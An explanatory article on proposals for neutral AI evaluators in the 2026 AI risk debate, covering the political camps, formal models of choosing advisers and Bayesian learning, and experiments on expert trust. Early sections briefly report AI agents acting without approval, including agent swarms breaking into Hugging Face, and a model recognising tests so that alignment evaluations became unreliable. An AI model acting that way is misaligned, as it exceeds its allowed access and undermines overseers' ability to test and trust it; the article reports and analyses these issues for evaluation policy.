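# Neutral technical evaluation of AI systems and disagreement among experts

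## The dispute over AI risk and the proposal for a neutral arbiter

People who build, study and govern artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is. Some expect AI systems to escape human control within years and think human extinction could follow. Others consider this unlikely or silly and worry more about the harms AI already causes, or about losing its benefits to heavy regulation or a foreign rival. Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the opposing sides often seem to get their facts from different experts. As one remedy, researchers and policy analysts propose creating technical evaluators, joint tests and shared benchmarks that all sides accept as a source of fact.

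Such a source would be an arbiter, meaning that the opposing sides accept its factual findings even when the findings go against them, which is harder than accepting favorable ones.

### The camps in autumn 2026

*The AI safety debate is confusing*, TPR's September 2026 guide to the factions, traces how the argument moved to the centre of American politics that month. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of gambling with people's lives. Both companies had recently disclosed incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) did things nobody had approved. In OpenAI's case, swarms of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown.

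The argument that followed had at least three sides. Effective accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as they can, because they expect medical advances, higher living standards and an end to dangerous work. The "tech right" wants the same and also wants the United States to beat China. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen speak for it. The populist right also supports President Donald Trump but wants nearly the opposite. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson fear that AI will harm jobs, children and traditional religion, and they distrust the technology industry's political power.

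Safetyists, including the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, worry most that autonomous machines could cause a catastrophe. Many effective altruists share this main worry. Their movement began with global poverty and later turned to threats to humanity's long-term future. TPR separates the two groups by occupation, saying that altruists fund the work while safetyists do it and campaign. The distinction is not sharp, since TPR itself classes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of a research institute, as an effective altruist.

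Two other camps reject the way the others frame the question. AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, point to harms from current AI, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance, and some of them think talk of extinction distracts from these harms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world gradually, roughly as electricity did.

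These camps follow party lines among top leaders but not further down. On September 14, President Trump wrote that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX", in a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the next day that the president meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. The Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, called for urgent action. Hindustan Times concluded that a partisan divide remained.

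Yet on September 15 Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Bannon attacked the AI industry from the same stage in Washington, at an assembly organised by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored what Hindustan Times judged the toughest bill in Congress, which would force developers to submit their models to the government for testing. Democrats were also split. Barack Obama and Kamala Harris endorsed a project to mend the party's ties with the technology industry, and the investor behind it had also supported a campaign fund that helped to weaken state AI laws. Executives disagreed too. The map accompanying The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* places Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk with Amodei in favour of slowing down, and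 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia against it.

So party predicts fairly well what congressional leaders will say about AI but is a rather bad guide to anyone else's views, though this may change. Brad Carson, co-founder of an Anthropic-backed group that campaigns for regulation, told Hindustan Times that every Democratic candidate in 2028 would favour some kind of pause. If he is right, an arbiter has little time to reach people before their views on AI split along party lines.

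Sanders and Bannon are both alarmed about AI, but they also disagree about what to do. Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans in every domain, and a treaty with China to pause advanced development. Bannon wants to cut China off. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he told the audience to send Chinese nationals in American laboratories home.

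### Tests and the people who run them

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. One simple method is to give the system a task and observe what it does. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded but made two errors, and a human had to step in for one of them.

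A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a system real problem reports from software projects and uses the projects' own tests to count how many problems the system fixes. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Kokotajlo, Kapoor, Narayanan and others, likens benchmarks to exams. Every benchmark is an evaluation, but the app trial was not a benchmark because it had only one task and no score to compare with another system's.

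A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's AI systems or checks its safety practices. For example, the nonprofit METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and published a summary on September 22, 2026.

People who talk about "trusted" evaluators tend not to distinguish between independence, neutrality and authority. An evaluator is independent if the party it tests does not control it, which can be judged from its funding, access, staff ties and right to publish. It is neutral if it has no stake in which side of a dispute the result favours. It has authority if it has the legal power to demand access or block a release, or an official position that makes its findings hard to ignore.

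An evaluator can be independent of the developer and have official standing without being neutral. In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced that the evaluation had found the models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. DeepSeek had no control over CAISI, which had the standing of the US government, but CAISI was not neutral. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates", and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the American document described Chinese models as "adversary AI".

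CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models lagged may be correct, but a reader in Beijing has an obvious reason to discount it either way. An evaluator can also be neutral in one dispute but not in another. A laboratory whose donors fear that AI will cause human extinction might have no stake in the rivalry between America and China, but a large one in the dispute between safetyists and accelerationists.

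### The proposal as a chain of four claims

An arbiter appeals partly because the camps share a distrust of what company leaders say about AI, though they draw opposite lessons from it. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Bannon urged people not to trust "anything" that AI oligarchs say, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future likewise warned against trusting "self-interested billionaires" and asked lawmakers to listen to independent experts instead.

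The more scholarly case rests on a shared interest in measurement. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* argues that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about speculative ones both need better tests, because current metrics follow no common standard and marketing teams can pick the flattering ones. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that about 75% of the AI ethics papers and 76% of the AI safety papers it covers share the theme that safety claims must be justified before they count as evidence. It names a joint account of what evaluations can establish as the largest opportunity for bringing the fields together. However, the theme is most common in papers where the two fields coexist without engaging each other, so they mostly raise this shared concern separately.

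Governments have moved in a similar direction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is meant to give policymakers a shared scientific understanding of AI, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before they have enough evidence may entrench useless rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Earlier and less disputed evidence would ease this dilemma.

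Put together, the proposal makes four claims:

1. Each side consults its own experts.
2. Some body can test AI systems neutrally.
3. Both sides will accept what it finds.
4. Accepted findings will narrow the disagreement or change decisions.

The proposal needs all four claims to hold. If the sides already listen to the same experts and disagree for other reasons, an arbiter would only give them what they already have. If no body can test neutrally, the arbiter would be another partisan. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. In practice, each claim can hold for some people and some questions and fail for others, so a finding that the committed camps ignore might still be worth having if it persuades a few undecided senators.

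Claim 3 already meets resistance both from sceptics of AI risk and from people alarmed by it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics attack some third-party evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims" and asks who funds the people testing for that risk. On the alarmed side, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, objects that evaluation organisations are not independent of the AI companies. These complaints could both be true, so criticism from both sides does not show that evaluators hold a middle position.

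Claim 4 has two parts joined by "or", and one can be true without the other. Sanders and Bannon agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to do. The Asterisk essay is an example of the reverse, since its writers differ enormously about where AI is heading but all want independent auditors to examine AI systems during and at the end of training. Agreement on facts is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement on policy, though it may well help.

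### What a test could settle

According to the Los Angeles Times column, a paper from the research organisation RAND attributes a person's choice of camp largely to how near the danger feels, how feasible it seems to control AI development, and how realistic it is to count on cooperation. Tests of AI systems are much more relevant to some of these judgements than to others.

Technical evaluations are best at establishing what a system can do now. If someone doubts that an AI agent can publish an app or break into a computer network, a well-run trial can show that it can. A failed trial is weaker evidence, because the agent might have succeeded with a better set-up. Testing how a system tends to behave is harder, because it may act differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 often said it was being evaluated. *The 2026 Singapore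 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recounts that Apollo therefore concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what people intend.

Rare failures impose a different, purely statistical limit on testing. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Ruling out a failure rate above *p* with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/*p* trials with no failures. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, argues that a laboratory can calculate in advance the strongest conclusion a result could support, and that claims about failure rates below a certain level must rest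 on other evidence. It also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless, calling it an overcorrection.

A neutral arbiter could do little to settle disputes over long-run forecasts. In the Asterisk essay, from late 2025, both sides expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan think the benchmarks poorly represent the work they are meant to measure, and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Even a perfectly trusted arbiter of the scores would not have resolved that disagreement. A test could still shift such forecasts if the two sides agreed beforehand which result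 would favour whom, and the essay's writers said they were working on such measures.

Johnson has acknowledged that AI's risks are rising, but he opposes hasty regulation because he thinks it would make America lose the AI race to China. An evaluation like CAISI's can show how far Chinese models trail American ones today, but it cannot show whether an American pause would let them catch up, or how bad that would be compared with the danger the pause was meant to avoid.

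Technical evaluation of AI systems cannot settle how much risk to accept. One bill in the House would require companies to use third-party evaluators and would let the Commerce Department suspend models that pose an imminent "catastrophic" risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. An evaluator might one day estimate the chance that a given model causes such an event. Legislators would still have to decide whether 50 deaths is the right threshold, whether one chance in a thousand is low enough, and whether the law should also cover children's use of chatbots.

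## Formal models of choosing experts and learning from shared evidence

People on each side of the AI dispute accuse the other side of listening only to its own experts. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models in which perfectly rational people listen only to their own side's experts, and others in which honest people share all their evidence and still disagree. These models describe idealised reasoners, so they cannot establish how real senators think, but researchers can use them to identify which disagreements would survive even if everybody reasoned well.

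### Why a rational person may want a biased adviser

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert concluded that, under reasonable conditions, a rational decision-maker who relies on imperfect advice should seek out advisers who share her leanings. This holds even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and she takes no pleasure in hearing her views confirmed.

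Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, use a simple set-up. Suppose a senator thinks there is an 80% chance that a new AI model is safe, and must decide whether to allow its release. She can ask one of two advisers. Each knows the truth half the time and reports it when he does. When he doesn't know, the optimist says "safe" and the pessimist says "dangerous".

If the optimist says "dangerous", she can be certain the model is dangerous, because he says so only when he knows. That happens in half of the 20% of cases where the model is dangerous, so his advice raises her chance of deciding correctly from 80% to 90%. When the pessimist says "dangerous", he may be guessing, so the chance of danger rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one in three. She would release the model whatever he says, so his advice is no use to her.

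The optimist is useful because he can surprise her. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes the same point about foreign policy, arguing that an adviser who unexpectedly recommends against his bias alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

The example treats both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the senator instead thinks that releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as blocking a safe one. With the same 80% confidence in the model's safety, she would now block it by default, and the pessimist becomes the more useful adviser. If the optimist says "safe", an 11% chance of danger remains, which is too high for her to release the model. If the pessimist says "safe", she would release it. So two senators who agree about the facts can rationally consult opposite experts because they weigh the two mistakes differently. Records of who cites whom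 are therefore not enough by themselves to show that people disagree about facts.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, put Calvert's idea into a short piece of algebra. A policymaker gets *p* + *e* from a project and 0 from leaving things alone. Here *p* is her own leaning and *e* is an unknown benefit, equally likely to lie anywhere between −*t* and *t*. An adviser knows *e* but has a leaning of his own, *a*, and can say only yes or no. He says yes when *a* + *e* is at least zero. If she follows his advice, she can expect

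(1/2*t*) × [*p*(*t* + *a*) + ½(*t*² − *a*²)].

This is largest when *a* = *p*, so her best adviser leans exactly as she does.

Compared with a like-minded adviser, any other adviser whose advice she follows lowers her expected payoff by (*p* − *a*)²/4*t*, which is often tiny. With *t* = 1 and *p* = 0.2, she expects 0.36 with a like-minded adviser, 0.35 with a neutral one (*a* = 0) and 0.20 with none. A colleague who leans equally far the other way (*p* = −0.2) expects 0.16, 0.15 and 0. These two could share a neutral adviser and each lose only 0.01. Strong partisans could not, because they would ignore advice against their position. A policymaker who favours the project, for example, ignores an adviser's "no" when *a* is below 2*p* − *t*, because she still expects a positive payoff from the project. With *t* = 1, a neutral adviser therefore cannot influence anyone whose *p* is above 0.5.

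Much of this depends on the adviser saying only yes or no. If he published *e* and policymakers could check it, each could add her own *p* and decide. Wing Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, likewise finds that when advice is coarse, people who prefer like-minded advisers tend to have their existing beliefs reinforced. An AI evaluator can therefore serve more people with differing views by publishing success rates and test conditions than by giving a verdict of "unsafe", because readers can then apply their own standards instead of relying on the evaluator's.

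Letterie and Swank also give a reason for politicians to choose advisers who don't share their views. If the policymaker needs parliament's approval, and the median member is firmly enough against the project, she does better with an adviser whose views are closer to that member's. A president who has to get an AI law through Congress therefore has more use for a neutral evaluator than a president who only wants to make up his own mind.

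Other models complicate the case for like-minded advisers. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) finds that an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder to gather evidence but reveals less of it, and that the decision-maker does best with some difference of opinion. In *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (Suen, 2008), people use their own prior beliefs to judge who is well informed, so they may overrate those who agree with them. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) describes a trade-off between sources with precise information and sources whose outlook the listener already understands. A new evaluator starts at a disadvantage because its outlook is unfamiliar, though people come to understand a source better as they observe more of its opinions.

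### Two advisers who pull in opposite directions

A decision-maker can also hear both sides. Krishna and Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), studied experts who know the truth but want to steer the decision. They found that consulting two experts biased in the same direction is never worthwhile, while consulting two with opposite biases always is. Experts with opposite biases still do not reveal everything if each speaks only once, but they may if they can rebut each other in a longer debate. Roughly, if one expert exaggerates a danger to get stricter rules, a second expert who wants looser rules has a reason to expose the exaggeration, while one who also wants stricter rules does not.

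A committee that heard a safetyist and an accelerationist, with rebuttals, might therefore learn a lot without a neutral arbiter. But the experts in this model know the answer. Two rival teams with enough access could both find out whether an AI agent can break into a particular network. Neither team knows whether humans will outperform AI in many jobs fifty years from now, so the committee couldn't learn that from their debate.

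Adding an adviser can also make the existing advice worse. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between a loyal but less informed adviser and a better informed but more biased one. Consulting both makes it harder for each to tell the truth. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader first drops the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful, then switches back to the loyal one when the bias becomes too large.

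### How two people should learn from one report

Now suppose both sides accept the same evaluator. Bayes' rule says how much a report should move each of them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A report's likelihood ratio is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a test reports danger 90% of the time when danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, a danger report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

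Take two people who put some danger at 20% and 1%. Their odds are 0.25 and about 0.0101. One danger report multiplies these to 2.25 and about 0.091, which correspond to probabilities of about 69% and 8%. Both people have moved the same way, both have reasoned perfectly, and the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 61. Further independent reports of the same strength eventually close it:

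| Danger reports | Began at 20% | Began at 1% | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 69.2% | 8.3% | 60.9 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 45.0% | 50.3 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 88.0% | 11.4 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 |

The first person's odds stay about 25 times the second's from the start through the fourth report. The percentages converge only because both approach 100%.

Both people learned from the first report, and it did not polarise them, although a researcher who surveyed them before and after it might conclude otherwise. The report could also create a policy dispute. If both would support a pause only when they thought danger more likely than not, they would have agreed to carry on before the report and would disagree after it. A reassuring report, with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, would have lowered their estimates of the danger to about 2.7% and 0.1% and nearly ended the argument.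 So whether accepted findings narrow a disagreement depends on where people start, what the findings are and how many there are. Researchers have used structured debates to test whether AI experts actually move by anything like these amounts.

### What distrust does to a strong result

Suppose readers think the evaluator has only a 20% chance of reporting honestly and otherwise reports danger regardless of the test result. If the danger is real, the probability of a danger report is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.98. If it is not, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.98 / 0.82, or about 1.2. The person who began at 1% ends at about 1.2%, and the person who began at 20% ends at about 23%.

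Moderate distrust also weakens the evidence substantially. A reader who thinks the evaluator is 90% likely to be honest should use a ratio of about 4.8, and one who thinks it is 50% likely should use about 1.7. Improving the test without improving the evaluator's reputation would help little. Even a perfect test could not raise the ratio above 1.25 for the reader with 20% trust.

The same reader should not discount a report of "no danger". By assumption, a dishonest evaluator would never issue one, so the likelihood ratio is the full 1/9. This is another example of Calvert's surprise. A reader in Beijing who discounts CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek would have had little reason to discount a finding that DeepSeek's models were ahead.

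Repeating the test does not solve the problem, because all the reports depend on the same evaluator's honesty. Four danger reports from an evaluator with 20% trust have a combined likelihood ratio of

(0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.1⁴ + 0.8) ≈ 1.16.

Four fully trusted, independent reports would give a ratio of 9⁴, or 6,561, while four reports from separate evaluators, each with an independent 20% chance of honesty, would give only about 2. The figure of 1.16 is even slightly lower than the ratio for a single report, because an unbroken run of alarms begins to suggest dishonesty. An honest evaluator with a 90% reliable test would probably miss the danger at least once in a long run of tests.

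A single all-clear changes this result. If the evaluator issues three alarms and one all-clear, the reader learns that it is honest, and the combined ratio is 9 × 9 × 9 / 9 = 81. These reports are therefore far more persuasive than four alarms. The example is artificial, since a cunning evaluator could issue an occasional all-clear to look honest. Still, a record that includes findings inconvenient to the evaluator's supporters is valuable evidence of honesty.

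Distrust can also deepen by itself. Both readers initially see a 20% chance that the evaluator is honest. After one danger report, the reader who put the chance of danger at 1% should lower his estimate of the evaluator's honesty to about 2.6%, while the reader who put it at 20% should lower his to about 6%. The report surprised the first reader more, so he should attribute it more to dishonesty. The readers now disagree about the evaluator as well as the danger, although neither has been unreasonable.

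### Unlimited data and no agreement

The classic result, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, is that people who start with different beliefs will eventually agree if they see the same informative data and none of them rules out the truth in advance. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this result depends on the assumption that people know how the data relate to the truth.

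Their model has two people who apply Bayes' rule perfectly, begin with different beliefs and watch the same endless series of public signals. Each is slightly unsure how often each signal should appear if the claim is true or false. In the long run, random variation averages out and both learn the actual frequency, *r*. Their final odds are then

old odds × (how likely they thought *r* was if the claim is true) / (how likely they thought *r* was if it is false).

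Suppose the signals are test results on an AI model. One reader expects a dangerous model to fail about 75% of the tests and a safe one about 25%. The other expects 80% and 20%. Each allows a margin of one percentage point and assigns a tiny probability to the tests being uninformative. If the failure rate settles at 75%, the first reader becomes almost certain that the model is dangerous. The second, who thought that rate nearly impossible for either kind of model, concludes that the tests are uninformative and returns to his original belief. More tests make both readers surer that the rate is 75% but do not resolve their disagreement.

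In Acemoglu and colleagues' version of this example, readers who start with probabilities of one-third and two-thirds end up at least about a third apart, however small their doubts about the tests. Each reader also expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

More failures can be weaker evidence of danger, because they may mean that the test is faulty. Their example is nuclear inspectors who find radioactive residue. Residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a faulty instrument. Similarly, if every model failed an AI benchmark, including models people had used harmlessly for years, that would suggest the benchmark was faulty.

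The theorem shows only that for every model in which people agree, some tiny doubt would break the agreement. Many other tiny doubts would not. Agreement survives if people's doubts have thin tails, as in a normal distribution, but it can fail if the tails are fat, so that very surprising frequencies remain fairly plausible. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubts are small enough, people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before they drift apart.

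For AI, that long period of agreement probably matters more than the infinite future, because developers replace models after a limited amount of testing. But the doubts in the AI dispute are not small. Kokotajlo's side and Kapoor and Narayanan's side expected similar benchmark scores and disagreed about what the scores meant. Richard Suen's *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (2025) finds that lasting disagreement also arises easily when people are unsure and disagree about how biased a public source is, even among people who follow Bayes' rule.

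The remedy in the model is for both people to share one account of how the signals work. If that account leaves little doubt about what the signals mean, they can expect to converge however much they disagree about the danger at first.

### When trust depends on agreement

In the models so far, people judge a source by its honesty or accuracy. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models people who judge a source by whether it agrees with them. One of its motivating cases is Lyme disease. Doctors disagree bitterly about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics, even though both sides want to help patients and read the same articles. Each side thinks the other's research is unreliable.

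In one model, simulated scientists choose between a familiar action that succeeds half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. The new action is in fact better, but each scientist starts with a random belief about whether it is. Those who favour the new action test it, and everybody sees all the results. All are honest and equally competent, and they want the same thing. If they treat everybody's evidence alike, they always reach a consensus, usually the correct one.

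O'Connor and Weatherall then add distrust. Let *d* be the distance between two scientists' beliefs, from 0 to 1, and let *m* be how quickly trust falls with distance. A scientist who hears of evidence *E* believes that it is real with probability

1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − her prior probability of *E*).

When *d* × *m* reaches 1, she ignores the report. If *m* = 2, she ignores reports from anyone whose belief differs from hers by 0.5 or more.

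Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of the simulations ended in a correct consensus, 10% in a false one and 50% in stable polarisation. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they depend on the settings, and a single permanent dissenter is enough for a simulation to count as polarised. The mechanism is more important, and one of their examples illustrates it. Two scientists start with confidence levels of 0.6 and 0.3 in the true theory. The first gets a good result and moves to 0.88, while the second partly discounts it and moves to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but they are now further apart, so the second will discount the next result more heavily. Even when trust never falls to zero, consensus takes two or three times as long on average. If people treat a distrusted report as evidence for the opposite, beliefs generally become less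 accurate still.

A follow-up, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), extends the approach to people who hold beliefs on several questions. Distrust can then spread, so that people who disagree about one subject end up disagreeing about unrelated ones.

Trusting everyone equally would not be a good solution, because some sources spread misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of the committee that tobacco companies set up in 1954, supposedly to study the health effects of smoking. They suggest it is better to be wary of sources whose results persistently differ from most others', whatever those sources believe. People can apply that rule to AI evaluators only if several evaluators test the same thing.

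They also propose that a neutral party, such as a group of independent researchers convened through the National Science Foundation, review the evidence on Lyme disease. They hope each side might trust people whose beliefs are closer to its own than its opponents' are. Their simulations did not include such a group, but under the formula, it could either succeed or fail. With *m* = 2, a sceptic at 0.2 ignores a believer at 0.99 but gives one-fifth of full weight to evidence from a reviewer at 0.6. If the reviewer's own evidence then moves him to 0.7 before the sceptic has moved, the sceptic ignores him too.

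"Neutral" here means holding a belief near the middle, which is different from having no stake in the answer. An honest evaluator may not be able to stay in the middle, because it may find out who is right. It might keep more of its audience by reporting measurements without giving its own estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Agreeing on the reading before the test

The two sides can avoid some of these problems by writing down, before a test, how probable each result would be if the danger were real and if it were not. The two probabilities for a result fix its likelihood ratio, and neither side can revise it after seeing the result. For a neutral evaluator, agreement on this ratio matters as much as the result. If one side reads a result as a ratio of 9 and the other reads it as a ratio of 1, the result will not lead them to agree, even if the evaluator ran the test carefully.

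Writing the numbers down also exposes inconsistent positions. On a pass-or-fail test, if a failure would raise someone's estimate of the danger, a pass must lower it. A sceptic who says in advance that a failure would prove nothing therefore cannot cite a pass as reassurance. The same applies to an alarmed person who dismisses a pass in advance and then cites a failure. The distrustful reader described earlier can consistently take an all-clear seriously and largely ignore an alarm, but only because he expects an alarm at least 82% of the time, and he would have to state that expectation beforehand.

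Such an agreement covers what the test means, but not whether the evaluator reports it honestly. Letting both sides watch the test, or run it themselves, would help with that. The two sides still start from different beliefs, but they can work out how much evidence they need. Bringing the person who began at 1% to even odds takes a combined likelihood ratio of 99. Two independent reports with a ratio of 9 each give only 81, so an evaluator who can afford only two such tests would know in advance that they could not bring him to even odds.

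## Experiments on which experts people trust

In models of honest learning, a person who hears an unwelcome report from a fairly trustworthy expert trusts the expert less but also changes her mind a little. Researchers can test whether real people do this by keeping an expert's qualifications the same and changing only his conclusion.

### One professor, two conclusions

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman studied why the public disagrees about facts on which scientists largely agree. They surveyed about 1,500 American adults and scored each person's values on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to doubt environmental dangers because they respect established authority and dislike interference with business, while egalitarian communitarians tend to believe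 in them because they dislike inequality and distrust industry.

Each participant imagined a friend who planned to read a book to help him make up his mind about an issue. The issues were climate change, underground storage of nuclear waste, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. The book's fictional author had a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another, and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers randomly assigned participants an excerpt in which he called the risk either high or low. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

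When the author called climate change a serious risk, egalitarian communitarians were over 70 percentage points more likely than hierarchical individualists to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, hierarchical individualists were over 50 points more likely to accept him. The gaps were about 60 points for handguns and 20 to 30 for nuclear waste. These estimates are for people some way from the average on both scales, so two people picked at random would usually differ by less.

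Participants also said what they thought most expert scientists believed, and their answers again varied with their values. Neither group's answers matched the National Academy's reports on every issue. Kahan and his colleagues suggest that people notice and remember the experts who agree with them, and so overestimate how many do. If so, two people could both sincerely promise to follow "the experts" on AI but have different experts in mind.

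The experiment is a limited guide to AI. Americans had argued about guns and the climate for decades, and the author was a stranger with no record of past findings, unlike an established evaluator. The participants were also ordinary adults, whereas Furnas and colleagues have surveyed political elites. Still, the result counts against trying to create an arbiter by hiring people with excellent credentials.

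### Bias or a sensible inference

One explanation is motivated reasoning, meaning that people want to keep the beliefs that suit their group, so they deny the expertise of anyone who threatens those beliefs. But someone who wanted only the truth would also judge an author's expertise partly by the author's conclusions. For example, a geographer who said that Paris was in Spain would lose credibility even with people who had no stake in where it was.

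Druckman and McGrath (2019) argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that most of the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning about the climate is equally consistent with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that climate change is a serious risk, and 80% sure that a certain professor is a real expert. She assumes that real experts are right about such questions 90% of the time and everyone else half the time. If the professor calls the risk high, her confidence in his expertise should rise to about 86%. If he calls it low, it should fall to about 68%. A reader who is 80% sure that climate change is not a serious risk, but shares her other assumptions, would adjust the opposite way, so the two would end up about 18 points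 apart in their confidence that the professor is an expert.

That is much smaller than the gaps Kahan and colleagues found on climate change. But if the reader is 99% sure of the risk and expects real experts to be right 99% of the time, the figures become 89% and 14%. Honest inference can therefore produce even the largest gap in the experiment if people are nearly certain of their views, so the size of the gap does not settle the dispute.

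A better test is how the reader's opinion about the climate changes. When the professor calls the risk low, the reader who began at 80% should fall to about 47%, even though she now thinks less of him. The one who began at 99% should still fall to about 92%. A reader who rates the professor lower but doesn't change her opinion about the climate at all is not learning in this way. Kahan and colleagues measured how readers rated the author, and those ratings fit either explanation.

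The difference matters to AI evaluators because people who are making honest inferences should respond to a record of accurate findings and to tests whose meaning they agreed on beforehand, while people who are protecting their group's beliefs may look for a new reason to reject each result. To reach the second group, an evaluator might do better to find a messenger from their own side. Both kinds of people probably exist, and many people are some of each. Researchers could estimate the mixture by paying participants for accurate answers and measuring how much closer the two sides' answers become.

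### Telling people that scientists agree

Telling people about a scientific consensus has mostly not driven them further apart. If each side dismisses experts who disagree with it, the message should have little effect and might even divide people more. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden and colleagues (2015) told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate. On average, people raised their estimates of the scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. The researchers argued that this shift led people to change their beliefs about the climate and then their support for action.

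Kahan (2017) reanalysed the same data in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion*. He found that people who saw the message about scientists did not differ significantly from a control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for public action.

*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports the same pattern for vaccines. People who perceived more scientific agreement also supported vaccination more. A consensus message raised participants' estimates of the agreement by about 10 points, but the experiments gave no causal evidence that it raised support. In one version of the final study, the size of the shift depended on people's trust in scientists and their prior beliefs, but not detectably on their ideology.

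*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for AI. In two preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers fixed their plans in advance, consensus messages increased support for beneficial uses of AI. However, such support is rather easy to raise, since few people are committed to opposing those uses.

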